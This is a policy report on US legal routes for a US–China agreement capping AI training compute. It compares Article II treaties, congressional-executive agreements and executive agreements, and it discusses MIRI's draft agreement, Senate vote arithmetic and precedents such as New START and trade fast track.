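# Treaty, Executive Agreement or Congressional Review: Legal Routes for US–China Limits on AI

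## What an AI limits deal would promise, and the legal forms open to a president

In an AI limits agreement, two or more governments accept restrictions on how their countries develop or use advanced artificial intelligence. The most commonly proposed restriction is a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a deal that left out either country would limit very little.

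The United States and China have held talks on AI and issued short statements, but no agreement between them caps AI training. A president who wanted to go further would have to choose a legal form for the commitment. US law offers several, from a treaty that needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to a statement the president makes alone. The choice determines whose consent the president needs, and it affects whether American AI companies have to comply and how hard it would be for a later president to withdraw.

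### Five kinds of promise

Proposals for a deal with China mix promises that have little in common legally. The least demanding is a promise to talk, through regular meetings, a hotline or a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the May 2026 summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that this process will take at least one to two years and produce something other than a single arms-control treaty. Part of the difficulty is that several agencies in Washington are competing to lead the evaluation of AI models, while Beijing has no agency with clear authority to do it.

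A government can also promise to limit its own use of AI. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI systems, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was brief and non-binding, but China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* rates it above anything the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes building on it with an official dialogue about military AI. As commander of the armed forces, the president can keep such a promise largely by giving orders.

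Limits on private training runs are harder because the president is making a promise about other people's conduct. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most use a threshold of training compute, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Laws and orders have generally used higher figures. The EU's AI Act places general-purpose models in its "systemic risk" class above 10²⁵ FLOP, and an executive order of Biden's, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Regulators like compute because they can detect and count it, but it is only a proxy for danger. The link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

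Under a deal, the US might also tell China in advance about large training runs, disclose where its data centers are, or let Chinese inspectors inside them. Much of that information belongs to companies, and some of it is secret for military reasons.

Finally, China might want concessions in return for accepting limits, and access to American AI chips is an obvious one. Members of Congress have tried to restrict chip sales to China. Lawfare describes the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill responding to the Trump administration's new export policy, and the earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve domestic customers before exporting to China. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate but was dropped from the final legislation.

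### A demanding example: the 2025 draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its governance team published a full draft of a US–China deal that other countries could later join. The draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles and includes strong versions of most of the promises described above. Article I commits each country not to develop artificial superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. Under the draft, an AI counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

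Nobody can test for that in advance, so the rules are based on compute. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains an existing model. For permitted runs above 10²² FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data for review and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

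These are low numbers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Under this cap, the leading companies would have to stop training models as large as the ones they already train. Scher and colleagues chose the figure to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap ships they already had.

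Article V would make the cap verifiable by monitoring hardware. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. The limit of 16 is based on how long training would take. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do small training runs but would find a forbidden one impractical. Owners would still own their chips and could keep running existing models.

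Other articles reach further into domestic life:

- Article VI requires tracking of all new AI chips. Sales between member countries would have a presumption of approval, which would amount to a large concession to China. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both governments.
- Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips.
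- Article IX tells each country to create or empower an agency that penalizes violators, and to pass whatever statutes the penalties require.
- Article X allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 a year in any one country.
- Article XII permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone who is building superintelligence.

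An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would govern all this by consensus. Short-notice inspections would need the council's approval, so each country could block one at its own sites. Each would also keep watching the other with its own intelligence services. In an emergency, the head of a new technical body could tighten the compute thresholds for thirty days without asking the council, so an American company's legal limit could change with no vote in Washington.

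The agreement would have no end date. A country could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but before leaving it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that it would cost industry money. They also concede that the political will for it did not exist in 2025.

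None of the draft's fifteen articles covers signature or ratification, although several deadlines run from the day the agreement enters into force. The closest thing is a note on precedent, which mentions that Congress passed an implementing statute in 1998 after the US ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, used the word "treaty" throughout. An accompanying page, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, suggests that ratification "might not be so hard" once the world is more aware of the danger. That is a guess about politics, and the page doesn't specify which American procedure it means by "ratified".

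Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the text, as happened with nuclear weapons. They also sketch a staged path that begins with a joint declaration by the two presidents, including a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The countries would then set up secure channels, make yearly confidential disclosures and give advance notice of big training runs. They would negotiate binding caps only after those steps. A president following that path might well use a different legal form at each stage.

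### The four legal forms

In international law, "treaty" covers binding written agreements between states generally, whatever their title. American constitutional usage is narrower. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, reserves the word for agreements that enter into force for the US only after the Senate has consented. MIRI's change of title from "treaty" to "agreement" therefore does not determine the procedure.

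An *Article II treaty* is an agreement the president ratifies under that article of the Constitution, once two-thirds of the senators present have consented. A *congressional-executive agreement* rests on an ordinary statute, passed by simple majority in both houses, that authorizes the agreement beforehand or approves it afterwards. A *sole executive agreement* rests on the president's own constitutional powers. The State Department lists four sources of this authority: representing the nation abroad, receiving ambassadors and recognizing governments, commanding the armed forces, and taking care that the laws are faithfully executed. None of the four by itself empowers the president to regulate private companies. A *political commitment*, such as the Lima statement, is a promise between governments that does not bind them under international law.

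The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* also lists executive agreements made under an earlier treaty, alongside congressional and sole agreements. The Supreme Court once upheld an agreement about criminal jurisdiction over American troops in Japan, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements. A president could use this route for AI only after a first treaty, but it might then be useful for the technical annexes that MIRI's draft leaves blank.

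Congress can use a review law to require the president to submit an agreement or political commitment to Congress and wait before carrying it out. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) distinguishes review laws that let the agreement or commitment take effect unless Congress enacts a disapproval from those that require Congress to approve it.

### Binding on the United States, binding on a company

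International law determines whether a promise binds the United States toward China, but American law determines whether it binds anyone inside the United States, so a promise can be binding under one and not the other.

The first three forms are equally binding under international law. A sole executive agreement obliges the US toward China as fully as a treaty does, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) explains. A government that breaks a political commitment, by contrast, may lose trust but violates no legal obligation. The same report cites a 2020 study that found that well over 90 percent of US international agreements since the late 1930s have been executive agreements.

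The ranking is different in domestic law. Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning that courts can apply them directly, and these rank equally with federal statutes. Many provisions in treaties and executive agreements are not self-executing, so Congress must pass implementing legislation before a court can enforce them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. If the Senate consented to a training cap that was not self-executing, the US would be obliged to China to observe it, but an American company that ignored the cap would have broken no enforceable law. Congress could also cap training by statute, with penalties, without promising China anything. For a deal to work as its negotiators intend, they need to settle both whether it binds the US internationally and whether courts can enforce it at home.

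The US told the UN's International Law Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments offer flexibility, with "minimal procedural or other requirements". Some must still be reported to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that the Case-Zablocki Act, as amended in 2022, requires the secretary of state to send Congress the texts of new binding agreements and certain non-binding ones every month, and to explain the legal authority for each. A non-binding instrument must be reported if it could reasonably have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. An AI accord with China would surely meet the first test. But the act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed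 forces or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding about military AI could be exempt.

### Presidential power with and without Congress

How far a president can go alone depends a good deal on what Congress has already done. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion sorted presidential acts into three categories, which courts have used as the standard framework ever since.

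Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. For example, a statute could let the president agree with China on an AI training cap and let the Commerce Department enforce it. A company that challenged an order under that statute would face the strongest presumption in the government's favor.

When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden an action, the president operates in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". A president's agreement to exchange the government's own safety-test results with Beijing would fall in this zone if no statute addressed it. Jackson thought such cases would depend more on events than on abstract theory.

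A president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he or she acts against the will of Congress. If Congress banned the sale of certain AI chips to China and the president promised them anyway, the promise could stand only if the Constitution gave the president a power over the subject that Congress cannot restrict. The Supreme Court appears to have upheld a president on that ground once, in a 2015 case about recognizing foreign states. The same argument would be weak for trade, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce.

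In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court treated the three categories as points on a spectrum. It upheld an executive agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis and suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran, although no statute directly authorized the suspension. The Court relied on a long history of presidents settling claims against foreign states with Congress's acquiescence. A president who capped private AI training by executive agreement would have no such history to cite. The argument is a little stronger for chip sales, because the Court has treated Congress's failure to pass a restriction as a sign of acquiescence, and a government lawyer could cite its failure to pass the GAIN AI Act. But that bill would have regulated chipmakers and would not have limited the president's power to make agreements.

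Courts dismiss many disputes of this kind without deciding the merits, because they find that the question is political or that the plaintiff has no right to sue. A challenge to a training cap might get further, because an AI developer ordered to halt a training run would have concrete losses, as did the companies that brought *Youngstown* and *Dames & Moore*.

### How the State Department chooses

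Within the executive branch, the choice of form follows the Circular 175 procedure, named after a State Department circular of December 1955. Officials may not negotiate a significant agreement, or even hold exploratory discussions about one, until the secretary of state or an authorized officer approves in writing. They request approval in an action memorandum that includes a legal analysis of the authority for the proposed form and discloses whether the deal would need new money or a significant new regulation. The department's lawyers, its congressional liaison office and other agencies with a substantial interest must clear the memorandum. For AI, those agencies would probably include Commerce and Defense. Officials must specifically request permission to sign, because permission to negotiate does not include it.

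The manual lists eight factors for choosing between a treaty and another kind of agreement:

1. how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the nation as a whole;
2. whether it is meant to affect state laws;
3. whether it can take effect without further legislation by Congress;
4. past US practice with similar agreements;
5. the preference of Congress;
6. how formal the agreement should be;
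7. how long it should last, how quickly the government needs it, and whether a routine or short-term agreement is desirable;
8. general international practice.

For a cap like MIRI's, national risk, the need for legislation and the long duration all favor a treaty, or at least involving Congress. Urgency favors an agreement the president can make alone. The manual doesn't weight its eight factors, and the preference of Congress is only one of them. If the lawyers find a serious question about the form, they consult other offices, and if it remains unresolved, the secretary decides. The manual calls for consulting congressional leaders as appropriate, but the executive branch makes the choice. The list is best read as describing what officials must consider, since it would rarely determine which form to use.

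### Durability and ease of adoption

The rest of this report compares the legal forms by durability and ease of adoption. Durability is how well a commitment survives a change of president or of the majority in Congress. Ease of adoption is how few people have to agree before the commitment takes effect, and how quickly they can do it. Forms that are easier to adopt tend to be less durable, because one person can often end a commitment that took only one person to make.

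Durability and speed both matter more for AI than for many other subjects. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and a twenty-year halt would have to last through five presidential elections. Delay would also weaken a compute cap. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that waited two years for approval would by then permit models that would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when negotiators agreed on it. The new technical body could lower the threshold to compensate, but only after the agreement had entered into force.

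## The Article II treaty: two-thirds of the Senate

An Article II treaty is the hardest of the four forms to adopt. The president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, which nearly always means winning a good number from the other party. The House of Representatives does not vote on the treaty itself, but it would vote on any spending or implementing legislation the treaty required.

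### From signature to ratification

Negotiators agree on a text, and the president or an authorized official signs it. If the treaty needs ratification, signing does not oblige the US to carry out its terms, though under international law a country that has signed should not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The State Department then prepares an article-by-article analysis, and the president sends it to the Senate with the text and a message requesting consent. The president has no deadline for doing this, and the Clinton administration, which signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998, never sent it to the Senate.

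Standing rules and custom govern what happens next, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. The Senate refers the treaty to its Foreign Relations Committee, which can report it favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or keep it in committee by not acting. Unlike a bill, a treaty doesn't die at the end of a two-year Congress. But if the committee has reported it and the full Senate hasn't finished with it by then, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again.

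A reported treaty waits at least one day on the Senate's Executive Calendar. The majority leader can then bring it to the floor with a motion that senators cannot debate. The Senate first considers the text and may amend it, though senators often agree unanimously to skip this stage. It then takes up a *resolution of ratification*, the document that gives the Senate's advice and consent. Opponents can prolong debate on a treaty as they can on a bill, and ending debate normally takes 60 votes. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting.

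The Senate's resolution authorizes the president to ratify a treaty, although people often say that the Senate itself ratifies it. The president ratifies by signing a formal instrument and exchanging it with the other government. A president who dislikes the Senate's conditions can decline to ratify.

### Counting to 67

If all 100 senators vote, consent takes 67 votes and 34 senators can block it. Absences slightly lower the number of votes needed. If 97 senators vote, for example, 65 are enough.

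The Senate elected in November 2026 has 56 members in the Democratic caucus, including two independents, and 44 Republicans. Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculates that a united Democratic caucus would need 11 Republicans to override a veto. A Democratic president with the same Senate would need the same 11 to get a treaty approved. But Donald Trump is president until January 2029. With every Republican behind him, he would need 23 votes from the Democratic caucus, or about two in five of its members, plus one more for each Republican who defected.

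| Republicans voting yes | Democratic caucus votes needed |
|---|---|
| 44 | 23 |
| 40 | 27 |
| 30 | 37 |
| 20 | 47 |
| 11 | 56 |

Either party could block a treaty alone. Blocking one takes 34 votes, which Republicans would have even if ten of their members defected, and Democrats even if 22 did. Democrats will run the Senate from January 2027, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026), so Trump would need their cooperation even to get a treaty a hearing and a place on the calendar.

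Votes may come in groups, however. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at Brookings and George Washington University, told Stevenson that a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because so few senators are moderates. A treaty is harder to rewrite this way because the other government has already agreed to the text.

### Conditions on consent

Since early in George Washington's presidency, presidents have not formally asked the Senate for advice while negotiating, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties*. Senators mostly give their advice afterwards, by attaching terms to their consent. These terms have different legal effects:

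- A *reservation* changes what the US is agreeing to. For example, the Senate might accept a training cap but exempt runs by the Defense Department.
- An *understanding* records how the US interprets a provision. One might specify that a "training run" does not include the ordinary use of a finished model.
- A *declaration* expresses the Senate's opinion on matters the treaty raises, or specifies its status in domestic law. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the most common declaration of the second type concerns whether the treaty is self-executing.
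- Other *conditions*, sometimes labeled provisos, often impose procedural requirements on the president. The Senate could require a yearly certification that China was complying, for instance.

If the Senate adds a term that changes the obligations between the two countries, the term needs China's agreement, whatever the Senate calls it. In a treaty with only two parties, a reservation is therefore close to a counteroffer. China could accept it, ask for something in return, or abandon the treaty.

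Senate changes to a treaty can lead the other country to reject it. In 1900 the Senate amended a treaty with Britain about a canal across Central America. Britain refused the amendments, and the two governments had to negotiate a new treaty, signed in November 1901. In 1978 Jimmy Carter needed votes for the first of two treaties handing the Panama Canal to Panama, so he accepted a condition from Senator Dennis DeConcini that let the US use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closed. Panama's government came close to rejecting the deal. Senate leaders saved it by adding language to the resolution approving the second treaty that disclaimed any right to interfere in Panama's internal affairs. The Senate approved each treaty by 68 to 32, one vote more than needed.

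Adding terms to a treaty is also easier than approving it. Approval takes a two-thirds vote, but amendments and reservations need only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service. From January 2027, 51 Democrats could attach a condition that turned Republicans or Beijing against the treaty, although ending debate on a contested condition might take 60 votes.

Senators would probably try to limit inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention barred reservations to its articles, but when the Senate consented to it in 1997, it still required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. If an AI treaty let Chinese inspectors review American code and training data, as MIRI's draft would, senators might well insist that the material never leave the building, or that inspectors never see parts of it. China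 would presumably want the same protection, and each restriction would make cheating harder to detect.

### New START: what 71 votes cost

New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, shows what a president may have to give to get a security treaty through a divided Senate. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on April 8, 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. An earlier treaty, START, had set similar limits until it expired in December 2009, so senators and both militaries had long experience with this sort of agreement.

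Obama sent New START to the Senate on May 13. The Foreign Relations Committee held a dozen hearings and approved a resolution on September 16 by 14 to 4, with three Republicans in favor. Floor debate began on December 15. On December 22 the Senate consented by 71 to 26, with all 58 members of the Democratic caucus and 13 Republicans voting yes. The treaty took effect on February 5, 2011, about ten months after the signing.

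The Democrats had reason to hurry in December, because they had lost seats in the November elections and their caucus would have only 53 members from January. If every senator voted, Obama would then have needed 14 Republicans instead of nine, and the committee would have had to report the treaty again.

Senators began bargaining over the treaty before it was finished. In December 2009 all 40 Republican senators and Joe Lieberman, an independent, wrote to Obama opposing further cuts in the arsenal without a significant program to modernize it. Together they had seven more votes than they needed to block a treaty. The administration responded with a ten-year plan to spend about $80 billion on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. It raised the figure to about $85 billion in November 2010, after months of talks with Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Senate Republican.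 It also planned to spend more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers.

Kyl voted no anyway. But the money helped win over Lamar Alexander and Thad Cochran, two Republicans on the Appropriations Committee, who voted yes after Obama repeated the funding commitment to them in writing two days before the vote. Congress appropriates money a year at a time, however, and for 2012 it provided less than the plan called for. The senators who had traded their votes for the spending had no way to hold later Congresses to it.

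Missile defense was the other main dispute. John McCain and John Barrasso proposed deleting a passage in the preamble that linked offensive weapons to defensive ones. The Senate rejected the amendment 59 to 37, after the treaty's supporters warned that any change to the text would mean reopening negotiations with Moscow. Instead, it stated in an understanding that the treaty restricted American missile defenses in only one narrow respect. Russian legislators studied the Senate's resolution before completing their own approval in January 2011, and attached their own statements about missile defense. The two countries ratified the same text but interpreted it differently, and the treaty still worked well enough for years.

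The Senate also attached more than a dozen conditions. One required Obama to seek talks with Russia within a year about shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. Another applied whenever the joint commission that handled technical questions was going to consider a proposal to improve how the treaty worked. The president first had to consult the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee about whether the change was really an amendment needing the Senate's consent. A similar condition would conflict with the emergency power in MIRI's draft to tighten the compute thresholds without a vote. Senators would be unlikely to give up their say over those thresholds, which are the most important numbers in the agreement.

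Ten months was fairly quick for a treaty of this importance, but it would be slow for a compute cap. On the trend Scher and colleagues estimate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would, ten months after signing, allow models as capable as those that took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at signing. An AI treaty would also lack New START's advantages, since there is no earlier AI treaty to renew and no inspection system that senators already know.

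### A route presidents seldom use

Between 1939 and 1989 the United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to a study prepared for the Foreign Relations Committee. Treaties made up about 6 percent of the total, or 14 a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress were concerned by the early 1970s that presidents were increasingly bypassing the Senate, and they responded with the reporting law now known as the Case-Zablocki Act. The law made executive agreements more visible, but presidents did not return to using treaties. Obama sent the Senate only about 40 in eight years.

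The Senate approves most of the treaties it receives, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. Presidents tend not to submit treaties they expect to lose, which raises the approval rate. Treaties that meet determined opposition usually remain pending, sometimes for decades, rather than being voted down. Harry Truman submitted the Genocide Convention in 1949, and the Senate consented to it in 1986. Bill Clinton submitted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, and thirty years later the full Senate still had not voted on it.

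A comfortable majority may not be enough. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of two-thirds. It fell short even though the convention drew heavily on existing American law and Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it.

When senators agree, though, the procedure is fast. Joe Biden submitted the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO on July 11, 2022, and the Senate consented 95 to 1 on August 3. The delay comes more from disagreement than from the rules. An AI treaty might move in weeks if an accident or a crisis had already persuaded most senators to support it. Without that support, New START and the Law of the Sea convention are better precedents.

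### What the Senate's consent buys

The Constitution makes treaties, like federal statutes, part of the "supreme Law of the Land". A treaty can therefore override conflicting state law, which would be useful if states' AI rules interfered with inspections.

Treaties and federal statutes rank equally, so when they conflict, American courts apply the more recent one. This is called the *last-in-time rule*. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of sugar from the Dominican Republic argued that a treaty exempted them from paying duty. The Supreme Court held that even if they were right about the treaty, a later statute imposing the duty would control. A later treaty provision can also override an earlier statute, but only if the provision is self-executing.

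Suppose the Senate consented, with the required 67 votes, to a self-executing cap on training runs. The cap would override any earlier federal statute that conflicted with it. But two years later Congress could pass an ordinary law permitting larger runs, which would need only a majority of each house and the president's signature (with 60 votes in the Senate if opponents filibustered). American companies could then rely on that law in court, although the US would still be bound by the treaty under international law and would be breaking its promise to China.

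Since *Murray v. Schooner Charming Betsy* in 1804, courts have read ambiguous statutes as consistent with international law when that reading is reasonable. Congress would therefore probably have to be fairly explicit to override an AI treaty. This makes an accidental override less likely, but a determined majority could still pass one.

Senate consent also shows Beijing how much political support a treaty has. A president who wins 67 votes has shown that a large part of the opposing party accepts the deal, and the next president may well come from that party. A signature alone shows only that the president who signed accepts it. Because the process is public, Chinese officials could also read the hearings and the Senate's conditions and learn where support was weak. How much this should reassure them is debatable, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate.

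Submitting an AI treaty to the Senate and losing the vote would be worse than not submitting it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 48 to 51, three years after Clinton signed it. China also signed in 1996 and has not ratified it either. If the Senate rejected an AI treaty, Beijing might have a similar reason to hold back, and any substitute the president offered would look weaker.

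### What senators have said about a deal with China

On September 23, 2026, the day before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump asking him to raise AI with Xi personally. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wanted a "formal agreement" on guardrails and standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, and technical means of verifying it. The Indian news agency IANS reports in *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, and cited the verified nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model.

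This goes well beyond support for talks, but "formal agreement" could describe any of the three binding forms. Even if all 17 and every Republican voted for a treaty, it would have 61 votes, six short of two-thirds.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent in the Democratic caucus, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and create a federal AI department. The department would have to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence elsewhere, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In early December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, as Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*.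 The pause is a domestic policy proposal, and a senator could support it without wanting a binding agreement with China.

Other senators have spoken only about dialogue. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Semafor asked several of them about the planned AI talks and found that their views didn't divide neatly by party. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, said the two countries needed to discuss parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to use the channel to steal intellectual property. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the September summit but said the US had to keep its lead in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).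 Lankford came closest of the Republicans to endorsing an agreement, but he didn't say what it should contain or whether it should be binding.

The fullest case for stopping at talks comes from outside the Senate, in the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*. R Street, a free-market think tank, supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes enforceable limits. It points to the Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their cap. When Japan left the naval treaty system in the 1930s, the countries that had complied were left with fleets planned around limits Japan no longer observed. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a huge weapons program.

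R Street argues that AI has nothing as easy to count as naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its capability. This objection is weaker against a compute cap, which counts chips and arithmetic operations instead. The biological weapons case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that convention had no inspection system. But the worry about secret cheating is serious, and it is the objection that a senator who shares Blumenthal's distrust of Beijing would raise in a treaty debate.

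Senators from both parties oppose concessions on chips. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has a bipartisan bill that would require location tracking on advanced chips. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has another, with Schumer, Kim and the Idaho Republican Jim Risch, to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversary countries. Both bills were part of a planned amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter on the same day that she and Schumer held a news conference against loosening export controls. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also signed Van Hollen's letter, and had joined an October 2025 letter in which Senate Democrats urged Trump not to bargain away AI chips.

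Those positions are compatible, but together they limit what a president could put in a treaty. MIRI's draft would open up chip sales to China. A treaty that did so would probably lose votes in both parties, including some of the 17, but without that concession China would have less reason to accept the cap.

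## The congressional-executive agreement: a majority of both houses

A congressional-executive agreement needs simple majorities in both houses instead of two-thirds of the Senate, and the House of Representatives votes on the international commitment itself. The Constitution doesn't mention this procedure, but Congress has used versions of it since the 1790s. It is now the standard form for trade agreements, but it has been used much less often for arms limits.

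### Approval before or after negotiation

Congress can authorize an agreement before the president negotiates it. Some authorizations are broad, such as the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets the president supply military aid on whatever terms he decides will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The CLOUD Act is much narrower. As the Congressional Research Service notes, it authorizes data-sharing agreements only with countries that robustly protect privacy and civil liberties. A narrow AI statute could authorize a training cap on condition that, for example, the intelligence agencies certified that they could detect violations. The president would not have to return to Congress after signing.

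The president can also sign an agreement first and then ask Congress to pass a statute approving it. Members then know what they are voting on, but the president must negotiate without knowing whether they will approve. Congress sometimes combines the two methods, authorizing the president to negotiate and sign but requiring a second vote before the agreement takes effect.

Advance authority would help keep thresholds up to date. A 2015 trade law let the president reduce certain tariffs by proclamation within set limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). A comparable AI law could let the president accept any cap between, say, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The two governments could then lower the cap within that range as algorithms improved, without another vote in Congress. Senators who distrusted the president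 would want a narrower range.

Whichever method Congress uses, the statute needs a majority in both houses. In the House, that is 218 votes if every seat is filled and every member votes. In the Senate, it also needs 60 votes to end debate if opponents filibuster. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, Trump would then need 16 votes from the Democratic caucus if every Republican supported him, compared with 23 for a treaty. A Democratic president with a united caucus would need four Republicans, compared with 11 for a treaty.

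That difference can decide whether an agreement passes. Together, the 17 Democrats who wrote to Trump and all 44 Republicans would be too few to approve a treaty but enough to pass a statute. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) passed the Senate in 1993 by 61 to 38, five votes short of what a treaty would have needed.

For a training cap, the added House vote is less of a hurdle than it looks, because a treaty cap with penalties for companies would almost certainly need implementing legislation, which the House would also have to pass. A president who chose a treaty could win the votes of 67 senators and then fail to get that legislation through the House. With a congressional-executive agreement, one bill can approve the deal and put it into domestic law.

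### Fast track for trade, and for AI

Congress can amend an ordinary bill, which is awkward when another government has already agreed to the text. For trade agreements, Congress solved this with a procedure called fast track, later renamed trade promotion authority. Congress sets negotiating objectives and requires the president to consult it during the talks. If the president follows the rules, both houses must vote on the implementing bill without amendments or a filibuster. Under the 2015 version, each house could debate for at most 20 hours, and the whole process could take no more than 90 days of session.

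Between 1985 and 2020 the United States entered into 16 comprehensive free trade agreements. Congress approved all of them by statute, and all but the agreement with Jordan under the fast-track procedure. Fast track gives the other government some assurance that Congress will not reopen a finished deal, so its negotiators can make their best offer.

The filibuster still matters because the law that creates a fast track is itself an ordinary bill. The 2015 law passed the House by 218 to 208 and the Senate by 60 to 38. It expired in July 2021, and Congress has not replaced it. Each house can also change its own rules, as the House did in 2008 when it voted to suspend the fast-track timetable for an agreement with Colombia that George W. Bush had submitted against the wishes of Democratic leaders.

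To copy the trade procedure for AI, Congress would have to define what counts as an AI agreement. Otherwise, presidents could put unrelated measures into a bill that nobody could amend. Congress would also need to set deadlines after which bills automatically leave committee. Trade bills go mainly to one tax committee in each house, but an AI agreement would concern the committees on foreign affairs, commerce, the armed services and intelligence, and without deadlines any of several chairs could hold up the bill. Congress already uses a related procedure for nuclear cooperation agreements under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act.

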